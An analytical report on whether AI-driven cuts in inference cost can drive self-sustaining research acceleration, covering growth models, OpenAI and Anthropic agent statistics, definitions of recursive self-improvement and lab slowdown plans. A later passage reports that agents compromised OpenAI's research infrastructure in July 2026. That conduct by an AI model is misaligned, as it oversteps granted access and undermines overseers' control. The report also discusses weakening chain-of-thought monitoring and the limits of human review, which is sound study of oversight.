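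*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company's supply of compute had also grown, so the record doesn't show that agents got more out of each chip.

Stronger evidence came after a new security rule on 7 August required the company to run its unreleased Astra model in more secure research environments. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models (training them by rewarding successful attempts) fell by 59.2 percent. About 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models within the same week. Researchers evidently had experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if a shortage of computing power for experiments was limiting their work.

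### Tests that have to wait for one another

More chips cannot always save time either. Adding researchers does not shorten a 100-day training run. Suppose a laboratory wants to make five changes to a model's architecture, and each change depends on the results of the previous one. If it can test each change in a 10-day run on a small model and then train the large model once, it needs 150 days. If results on the small model are poor predictors of results on the large one, and each change needs a full 100-day run, it needs 500 days.

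SpecPilot's search had the same structure on a smaller scale. Its rounds on any one system had to run in order because each built on the last, and it kept an average of about three chips busy. A laboratory could have given it 300 chips, but the agents would then have tried many more ideas per round without seeing the results of the round before.

This is one reason why the exponent λ, which measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, is probably below 1. OpenAI's researchers have been adding agents quickly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November figures, reports that agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5 when the increase began. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth had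 run at least 16.

If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labour per researcher, including the researcher's own day, rose from 1.5 to 6.7 days, or about 4.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden guess that each doubling of research labour multiplies the pace of software progress by 2^0.3, or 1.23, so 4.5 times the labour would make progress only 1.6 times as fast. An agent's day is surely worth less than a person's on many tasks, so the real effect would be smaller.

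OpenAI's own measure of progress is consistent with a modest effect so far. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period since late 2024. The two indices may not be quite comparable, and most of the growth in agent use came too late to affect models released during that period. The index also measures capability, so it can't be used to tell how quickly OpenAI's running costs fell.

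### Improvements that only work at scale

With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory also loses some improvements that would have been worth having on a larger one. Gundlach's study of older model designs, which attributed most of the gains in training efficiency to changes that depend on scale, suggests that this loss could be large. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

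capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used in training. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. With T at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising A further to 50 adds nothing. If the laboratory then doubles its training compute to 20, capability jumps to 400, because it can use more of the better algorithms it already had.

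Real progress is less extreme. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, training efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, so algorithms developed for large models also help small ones, but much less. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies efficiency by nearly 100 and the slower one by 7.6. A laboratory with no new chips may manage only the slower rate.

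Kernels and scheduling can be improved without a larger training run, so an efficiency-only loop can start without new chips. Once the serving software approaches its limit, further gains will have to come from new models, where scale matters.

### What agents can and cannot do without help

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's researchers still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. From January to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents wrote.

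Two months later, OpenAI reported that agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The company cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its November report, as reported in the Russian report and in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

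| Kind of task | Share that agents completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

An efficiency-only loop depends most on the work in the last row. A laboratory can save a lot of time on monitoring its training runs and still make little progress towards cheaper inference.

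How much this matters depends on how long it takes to find out that an attempt has failed. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the engineer does the task by hand. With a 79 percent success rate, the engineer spends 1.1 hours on average instead of three, a saving of 62 percent. With a 25 percent success rate, the average is 2.75 hours, a saving of only 8 percent. An automatic evaluator that took none of the engineer's time would raise the second saving to 25 percent. It would also let the agent try repeatedly. Eight independent attempts, each with a 25 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 90 percent of the time, although in practice an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again.

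This may explain how OpenAI could report both that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten its kernels, saving 20 percent, and that agents fail at three-quarters of the serving code that researchers give them. In a kernel search, a failed candidate uses only a little chip time, so SpecPilot could succeed even though its controller rejected most changes. Much of the remaining work on serving software has no such score, such as finding out why a cluster slows down on certain requests or fitting a new cache into code that several teams maintain. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar contrast in the test results that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their models. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems.

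Amdahl's law applies to engineers' time as well. If agents did three-quarters of the work on each change to the serving software instantly and at no cost, engineers would still have to do the remaining quarter, so the team could make at most four times as many changes unless the laboratory hired more engineers.

People also still choose most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining staff credited all of these ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher's idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring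 still credited every idea to people.

Several researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing. One had no confidence that humans would keep this advantage, and an Anthropic study cited by Cunningham and colleagues gives that view some support. The study compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

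Poor taste should also matter less for an efficiency-only loop than for research in general. Engineers who want a faster kernel with the same output already know what counts as a good result, and they can use a calculation like SpecPilot's to find where the time is going. Taste matters more in choosing an architecture, because a laboratory can afford to train only a few of the candidates at full size.

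### Getting changes into service

The fourth assumption was that engineers can put improvements to use quickly. Sometimes they have. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula went into use across Google, and the savings OpenAI reported in July 2026 came only three months after its previous ones. But software that serves the public needs review. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers found mistakes that needed substantial correction in work that had seemed complete. If each change needs a day of an expert's attention before release, a team of ten experts can release at most about 2,500 changes a year, even if agents propose far more. Agents could help with the review, but only for changes they can judge at least as reliably as an expert.

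Risks from the agents can also cause delays. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service where it ran training jobs after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and teams had to reorganize their work around them. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

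OpenAI's example concerned training, but agents that can alter the software serving hundreds of millions of people are at least as great a security risk. A laboratory would reasonably want strict controls on them, and each control adds delay between finding an improvement and using it. Burtsev's result implies that such delays limit how quickly a lead can grow, even if the return to research is well above 1.

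### Who gets the savings

When a laboratory cuts its inference cost, it can lower its prices, keep the difference as profit or spend it on research. Only spending on research feeds the loop directly. Lower prices can also increase use enough to absorb all the savings. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using in more places. Economists call such an increase in use a rebound.

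Suppose a laboratory makes inference 25 percent more efficient, which cuts its costs by 20 percent, and lowers its prices by the same percentage. The number of chips this frees depends on how much more customers use the service at the lower price.

| Rise in use for each 1 percent fall in price | Tokens served | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 1.12 times as many | 11% fewer |
| 1 percent | 1.25 times | the same |
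| 1.5 percent | 1.40 times | 12% more |

In the last row, the laboratory has fewer chips left for research after the saving than it had before, unless it buys more.

OpenAI does not seem to have had spare chips. When it announced GPT-5.6's efficiency gains in July, it described demand for models as growing faster than capacity. Its finance chief, Friar, wrote that as models improve, more work becomes worth doing and customers spend more. Neither statement separates the effect of lower prices from that of better models, and better models may explain most of the demand. But if either one increases use faster than efficiency improves, customers will need more chips.

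The efficiency-only loop depends on researchers using many more tokens as tokens get cheaper. Use has risen at OpenAI, where the median researcher used more than 600 dollars' worth of agent time a day in mid-August, 1,500 in September and 2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, the figures were about 7,000, 11,000 and 23,000 dollars. October's median comes to 600,000 dollars a year per researcher, assuming 250 working days.

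These figures use list prices, and OpenAI's own cost is probably much lower. A new flagship model with a higher price could also raise the figures without more work getting done. But agents' working time rose 11-fold, which suggests that the growth was mostly real. Even in June, the heaviest 1 percent of Codex users at OpenAI regularly had agents work a combined total of more than 60 hours in a single day.

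OpenAI said the agents' share of research compute grew 100-fold in the six months to July, which also shows that they took capacity from other research. The company has not published the starting share, so we don't know how much they took. A rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would have barely affected experiments, but a rise from 0.3 to 30 percent would have taken nearly a third of the chips that could have run them, making the objection about competing for chips serious. OpenAI's total supply grew at the same time, so experiments may still have had more chips than before.

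This growth doesn't show that cheaper tokens caused researchers to use more of them. The agents became able to do longer tasks over the same months, which would have raised token use at any price. To measure the effect of price alone, OpenAI could lower the internal price of one unchanged model for some teams and see how much more those teams used it and whether they produced more.

A laboratory that puts every dollar it saves on serving into research still gets only a limited boost. Suppose it spends 10 billion dollars a year on serving customers and 5 billion on research compute. The first 20 percent cut in serving costs frees 2 billion and raises the research budget by 40 percent. A second 20 percent cut frees 1.6 billion and raises the budget by 23 percent, and a third frees 1.28 billion and raises it by 15 percent. Even if serving became free, the research budget could not exceed 15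 billion, three times its starting size. To increase the budget further, the laboratory needs to earn more from customers or raise money from investors.

### Buying chips with the revenue

A cheaper or better service can bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and so allows more research. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop and say it already operates within individual companies. It can make efficiency improve very fast even if the software loop is far too weak to accelerate.

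The growth equation from the last section shows how. If the stock of chips K grows at a steady rate, and r is below 1, efficiency settles at a steady rate of its own:

growth rate of efficiency = r ÷ (1 − r) × growth rate of chips

The table applies this to a laboratory that each year triples the number of chips running its AI researchers. The formula uses continuous growth rates, so the multiples in the table compound.

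| Return to research | Yearly gain in efficiency | If the chips stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25 | 1.4-fold | progress slows |
| r = 0.5 | 3-fold | progress slows |
| r = 0.75 | 27-fold | progress slows |

The last gain would soon reach hardware limits, but the middle row is plausible. A laboratory in that position could truthfully report threefold gains every year, but once it stopped adding chips, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

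The revenue loop can also push progress past the threshold for acceleration. If each 1 percent gain in efficiency brings in enough money to enlarge the stock of chips by κ percent, the condition becomes

r × (1 + κ) > 1

If r is 0.6, the last section's estimate without capability gains, κ has to exceed about 0.67. If r is 0.5, κ has to exceed 1, so doubling efficiency would have to more than double the number of chips. Progress that accelerates this way is not self-sustaining in the sense used here, because it stops if the supply of new chips stops.

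It isn't clear how large κ is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but note that investors finance most of the companies' spending. The number of chips a laboratory buys therefore depends largely on what investors expect it to earn later. A reported cost saving might raise those expectations, and an operating loss might lower them, regardless of how efficiency changes.

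If one laboratory saves money, it can also buy more chips, outbidding others without moving the price much. If every laboratory does so at once, they compete for the limited number of chips that factories can make and data centres that builders can finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI later put the figure at 2.6-fold. Better chips account for part of that growth.

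Factories and power supplies take years to build, so the loop through revenue is much slower than the loop through software. It can also meet local opposition, which software savings would not. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local resistance had led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, cancelled projects were worth 85 billion dollars. For a laboratory with a return to research of 0.5, efficiency would grow only as fast as its chips in the long run. If cancellations cut its yearly chip growth from threefold to twofold, its yearly efficiency gain would eventually fall to twofold as well.

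## Cheaper systems, more capable systems and recursive self-improvement

A loop that only improves efficiency could run for years and give a laboratory far more AI researchers, none of them more capable than the first. In other loops, better training methods can produce a more capable model, which helps find still better methods. Revenue from a better model can also pay for more chips. People call all of these loops recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how strong the feedback must be for the term to apply.

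### Who means what by the term

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky later popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement". METR distinguishes three current meanings:

- Any feedback from what models can do to the improvement of models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use the term this way.
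- Feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, which is the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's meaning.
- Fully autonomous improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use this meaning in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Full autonomy does not guarantee acceleration. If AI systems did all of a laboratory's research but r were 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would still take longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against I. J. Good, who thought an intelligence explosion would follow automatically. Acceleration could also begin while people still did part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loosest meaning of "recursive self-improvement" could apply to almost any technology. To avoid confusion, they don't define the term technically and instead ask whether the feedback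 is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that researchers use terms such as "self-refine" and "self-play" for very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to one that does AI research, so the terms alone tell a reader little about which is meant.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a test for recursive self-improvement based on work, which could mean the number of operations a computer performs. A system must help produce its successor, and the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work. This must hold from each generation to the next. Sunehag measures each improvement relative to the system that produced it, so if a laboratory cut the cost of a million tokens from $10 to $8,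 a comparable second cut would bring it to $6.40 and would have to take less work than the first.

For the efficiency-only loop, this test gives the same threshold as the growth equation. As efficiency A rises, the research needed for the next 1 percent gain grows in proportion to A^β, but each unit of research needs only 1/A as much computing. The computing needed for each gain therefore falls only if β is below 1, which with λ = 1 means r is above 1.

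Progress can speed up for a while without passing the test, because work can move from people to machines. Suppose one improvement takes 100 hours of human work and 1,000 hours of chip time, and the next takes 20 human hours and 5,000 chip hours. If a team can supply 10 human hours and 1,000 chip hours a day, and the two kinds of work can overlap, the first improvement takes ten days and the second takes five. Progress is twice as fast even though the total hours of work have risen nearly fivefold. Chip time limits the second improvement, so saving more human hours would not speed it up.

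### Kernels, chips and smaller copies

The definitions give different answers in cases that are close to what laboratories already do.

| | A model rewrites its own kernels | A model designs the chip it runs on | A model trains a smaller copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | Yes, if it then does AI research | Yes, once it does research on the chip | Yes, if the copy does AI research |
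| Faster than exponential growth | Only if r is above 1 | Only if the loop overcomes long delays | Only if extra copies outweigh lost ability |
| Full autonomy | No, since the weights stay the same | No, since a chip is not a new model | Possibly, but the successor is weaker |
| Less work for the next equal gain | Only if β is below 1 | Depends on how one counts work | Only for gains the copy can still find |

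GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its own kernels. Whether it improved itself depends on whether the system includes the software that runs the model, since its weights did not change. Sunehag's test requires the evaluator to define the system's boundaries before comparing anything. OpenAI has not published how much work each successive saving took, so outsiders cannot apply the test. SpecPilot's agents, which tuned other models, needed more work for each later gain on the same system, but their stored discoveries made the next system easier to tune.

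OpenAI's models helped to design Jalapeño, the company's inference chip, though people led the project. A chip that does the same operations twice as fast reduces the time, and perhaps the electricity, needed to design its successor, but not the number of operations. Whether it reduces the work therefore depends on which of these counts as work. There is also a long delay before a better design can be used in research. If that delay is a year, Burtsev's limit implies that with a reproduction number of 1.5 a laboratory's lead could double every 20 months at best. Each round also needs new chips, so the loop cannot be self-sustaining in the sense used here.

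A smaller copy of a system is cheaper to run but less capable. Suppose the original solves a certain research problem in 25 percent of attempts and costs 1 unit per attempt, while the copy costs 0.1 units. The original then costs an average of 4 units per success. The copy costs 2 units per success if it solves the problem in 5 percent of attempts, but 5 units if it does so in only 2 percent. Checking the results reduces the copy's advantage further. If testing each attempt costs another 0.1 units, the 5 percent copy costs 4 units per success and the original 4.4. More attempts don't help with a problem that the copy can never solve.

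### More copies and longer reasoning

Making a model cheaper to run doesn't add to its knowledge, but its owner can do more with it, for example by running more copies at once. Sunehag cites Toby Ord's estimate, from OpenAI's published results on the cybersecurity benchmark SEC-Bench Pro, that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If inference cost a quarter as much, sixteen agents could match the single agent's score for the original price. If they shared the tokens evenly, each would write a quarter as many as the single agent, so they could finish in as little as a quarter of the time.

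Very large groups of AI agents can reach results that a single agent might not. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or roughly 41 per agent per second. At 10 dollars per million tokens, those tokens would cost 1.3 million dollars. A tenfold gain in inference efficiency would make the same effort affordable for a university department. Sunehag calls success that takes this much work "grind", as opposed to "grasp", which means doing well with little work.

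Another way is to let the model reason for longer on each problem. Ord's rule of thumb in his essay for Forethought is that

effective tenfold increases in computing = tenfold increases in training + 0.7 × tenfold increases in inference

If inference becomes ten times cheaper, a user can buy ten times as much reasoning for the same money. By this rule, that is equivalent to using 10^0.7, or about five, times as much training compute. A 20 percent cost cut is equivalent to 1.17 times as much training compute, which would add about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same as the step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The rule is an average, and longer reasoning helps most on problems with checkable answers and on tasks that take people a long time.

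Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to compare a cheaper model with a more capable one:

AI labour = number of copies × e^(γ × capability in index points)

They put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Doubling inference efficiency doubles the number of copies, and so AI labour. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which multiplies labour by between 2 and 3.9. For the same percentage gain, a loop that makes models more capable is therefore at least as strong as the efficiency-only loop, and perhaps twice as strong. This fits Davidson and Houlden's decision to double their r to allow for smarter models. But γ comes from a 2023 study of older models that Ord also uses, so this calculation and Ord's are not independent evidence.

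### Turning slow reasoning into quick answers

A developer can also use expensive reasoning to train a model that needs less of it. Ord describes this as iterated distillation and amplification, and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, the program DeepMind used to master the board game Go in 2017.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. Before each move, a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead. This step, called amplification, made it play much better but took much more computation. DeepMind had two copies of the amplified player play 25,000 games against each other, then trained the network to predict the search's choices directly, which is called distillation. Without search, the new network played better than the old one. Adding search made it stronger again, so DeepMind repeated the process.

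Within 72 hours the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could no longer learn anything useful from its own search. Its estimated Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055, about the level of a professional, without it. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s.

Distillation therefore produced a network that plays at professional strength with one pass per move. But most of the full program's strength still came from the search. With a gap of 2,130 rating points, the network alone would be expected to score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

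For language models, the developer would let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers directly, and then let the new one reason at length. Ord thinks this could improve general ability quickly and is arguably a form of recursive self-improvement. He also says it could fail by reaching a plateau early, needing a larger model at every round, or taking years of engineering.

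The writer Gwern Branwen made a similar case in early 2025, with more attention to cost. He suggested that the main use of a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 was to produce training data. When the model reaches a right answer after many wrong turns, the developer can remove the wrong turns and train the next model on the rest. A company might never sell its most expensive model, because it could use the computing power for further rounds of this training. A model that costs a thousand times too much to serve would be followed by a better one that costs a hundred times too much, then ten times, until the cost was no longer excessive. He acknowledged that this kind of training might give only a one-time boost.

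One reader asked where the feedback would come from, since no rule determines whether a book summary is good in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won. If another model grades the answers, the reader argued, training can't take the student beyond the grader's knowledge. Even in mathematics, a wrong proof can end in a correct answer, and the reader had seen this in o1's work on nearly every question of a university competition. Branwen answered that developers can impose strict standards too early. If one attempt in 1,000 reaches the right answer, also requiring a flawless formal proof might leave nothing to train on, so a developer could accept any right answer at first and require a proper method later.

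AI systems have since proved new theorems in a form that Lean can check, so mathematics now has strict feedback, as kernel optimization does. The objection remains strong for work with no such checker.

More efficient inference directly reduces the computing this process needs, because amplification consists of running the model. If generating attempts uses 90 percent of the computing in a training round, doubling inference efficiency cuts the round's computing by 45 percent. φ, which measures how far efficiency gains stretch experimental compute, would then be about 0.9, far higher than for a search that trains new architectures from scratch. This is probably the most important way for a loop that starts by reducing running costs to produce a more capable model, though the gain from each round could still shrink quickly.

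### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI system could become extremely good at making algorithms faster while improving much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that improve algorithms "narrow" capabilities and those that matter to the wider economy "broad" capabilities. Only narrow capabilities feed back into algorithmic progress, so efficiency gains could accelerate while gains in broad capabilities did not.

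Suppose successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 6 and 3 months and add 4, 2 and 1 points of broad capability. Efficiency accelerates, but broad capability grows at a steady third of a point a month, because each doubling takes half as long as the last and adds half as much. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could happen if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms can't replace.

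They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making inference faster, and less in designing architectures. Anthropic's measurements fit this pattern.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed-up of a small training program | about 3-fold (May 2025) | about 52-fold (April 2026) |
| Next step better than the researcher's, when the researcher had gone off course | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
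| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same training program four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends on how slow the starting code was and is weak evidence about real training runs. The comparison between models is more useful.

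Judgement improved much less, and the 64 percent overstates the model's ability because Anthropic chose 129 moments at which the researcher's next step had sent the work off course. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, another Claude model judged the AI's suggestion better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude also decides whether a coding session succeeded, so faults it tends to miss could raise the coding score.

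Another Anthropic experiment gave agents a whole research project with a clear score, on how well a weak model can train a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100 percent meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. Claude agents reached 97 percent in a combined 800 hours and spent about 18,000 dollars on computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

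Cunningham and colleagues call the division between narrow and broad progress a strong simplification. Narrow progress could include much of mathematics and coding, and some of it could spread to tasks that are harder to check. Some inference work also falls outside the narrow category. Agents at OpenAI completed only a quarter of their assigned serving-code tasks without help, so even if kernel work speeds up, the rest of the serving software could still hold back progress.

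### The laboratories' plans

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

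Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. The sample is small and the question was about assistance, so the poll is weak evidence about who could lead a project.

Cheaper inference is part of both companies' plans. OpenAI argues that automated research can bring down the cost of advanced intelligence for people everywhere. Favaro and Clark describe a future in which AI systems build their successors and the pace of progress depends entirely on computing, or on how quickly the systems find efficiencies in training and inference. For now, they think it more likely that people will still choose the research directions. Anthropic already produces more code than its staff can review, which limits how much faster it can go.

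Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the current pace of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. He doesn't think the field should speed up research in the short term. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until laboratories share safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. His main reason is that OpenAI relies on reading its models' written reasoning to detect bad intentions, and this method is becoming less reliable. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress.

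Kahn argues that the essay's reasoning is circular. Pachocki's best reason for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems, so the proposed response to powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. Both of his claims could be true, but they provide no rule for when a laboratory should stop.

The call for a slowdown has support outside OpenAI's management. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Favaro and Clark want a pause to be possible, and expect Anthropic would join one if the other leading developers stopped in a way everyone could verify. They warn that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

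An agreement that covered only large training runs could leave an efficiency-only loop running. During a training pause, a laboratory could use its idle chips to run more copies of a finished model and have them look for cheaper ways to run it. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models within a week. OpenAI has said that discussions about the pace of progress should cover what happens to computing power affected by new controls.

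Pachocki also gives a reason to expect less from this loop. He thinks researchers discover new algorithms largely while working toward larger training runs, and says that important ones tend to come with more computing. If so, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would run short of good ideas sooner than past trends suggest.

### If running costs fell suddenly

Forecasters who estimate a new system's impact from the number of copies its owner can run could be badly wrong if the running cost changes after release. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in reasoning reduced Davidson's 300,000 copies to 3,000. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would restore the 300,000 copies on the same chips, without a new training run. Thousands to tens of thousands of people contribute to current AI progress, so the AI workforce could go from smaller than the human workforce to many times larger.

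The size of a sudden gain depends on its source. SpecPilot's limit for one model on one chip was a gain of about 2.6 times, which would turn 3,000 copies into 7,800. Kernels and scheduling therefore cannot produce a hundredfold gain unless the starting software is extremely wasteful. Distillation might produce one, but the laboratory would have to train the smaller model and check that it could still do the work.

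A sudden fall in cost would also shorten a period that Ord considers useful, when human-level systems exist but cost more than people. If such a system cost ten times as much as a person and its cost fell threefold each year, it would take about two years to match the cost of a person. A single tenfold saving would remove those two years.

Cheaper inference would make rules based on training compute less reliable. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, but Ord points out that a model trained with 10²⁴ might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer using that much inference costs 100 dollars, which limits how often anyone would pay for one. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut the cost to one dollar. Stolen weights would also be worth more, because high running costs are part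 of what makes a stolen model hard to use.

If AI systems became cheaper to run, monitoring by AI would get cheaper too, but human review would not. If people checked 1 percent of the work of 3,000 copies, they would have to read the output of 30. With 300,000 copies, they would have to read the output of 3,000, or check only 0.01 percent of the work.

Some people see efficiency gains as ordinary engineering that AI will speed up without changing its nature. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, explains why. Most researchers look for small improvements within known methods, and such work tends to have diminishing returns. The essay cites Amodei's estimate that laboratories become about four times as efficient each year, and considers what might happen if they had ten times as many researchers.

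| Effect of the extra researchers | Yearly gain | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| 20 percent more progress | 4.8-fold | 2.9 years |
| Twice the progress | 8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Ten times the progress | 40-fold | 15 months |

The essay considers the last row unlikely, because human researchers may already have found most of the practical gains. In each row, the rate rises and then stays constant, so none describes a self-sustaining acceleration.

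The ordinary-engineering view fits the savings that companies have published. OpenAI's measured gains in July were no larger than the older trend would bring in a few months, and nobody has shown that one saving made the next one easier. Fast ordinary engineering can still change how many AI systems a laboratory has doing research. Even the 4-fold yearly rate, if it applied to running costs, would turn 3,000 copies into 48,000 in two years on the same chips. Outsiders could follow such a change only if laboratories published their running costs and the number of copies doing research.
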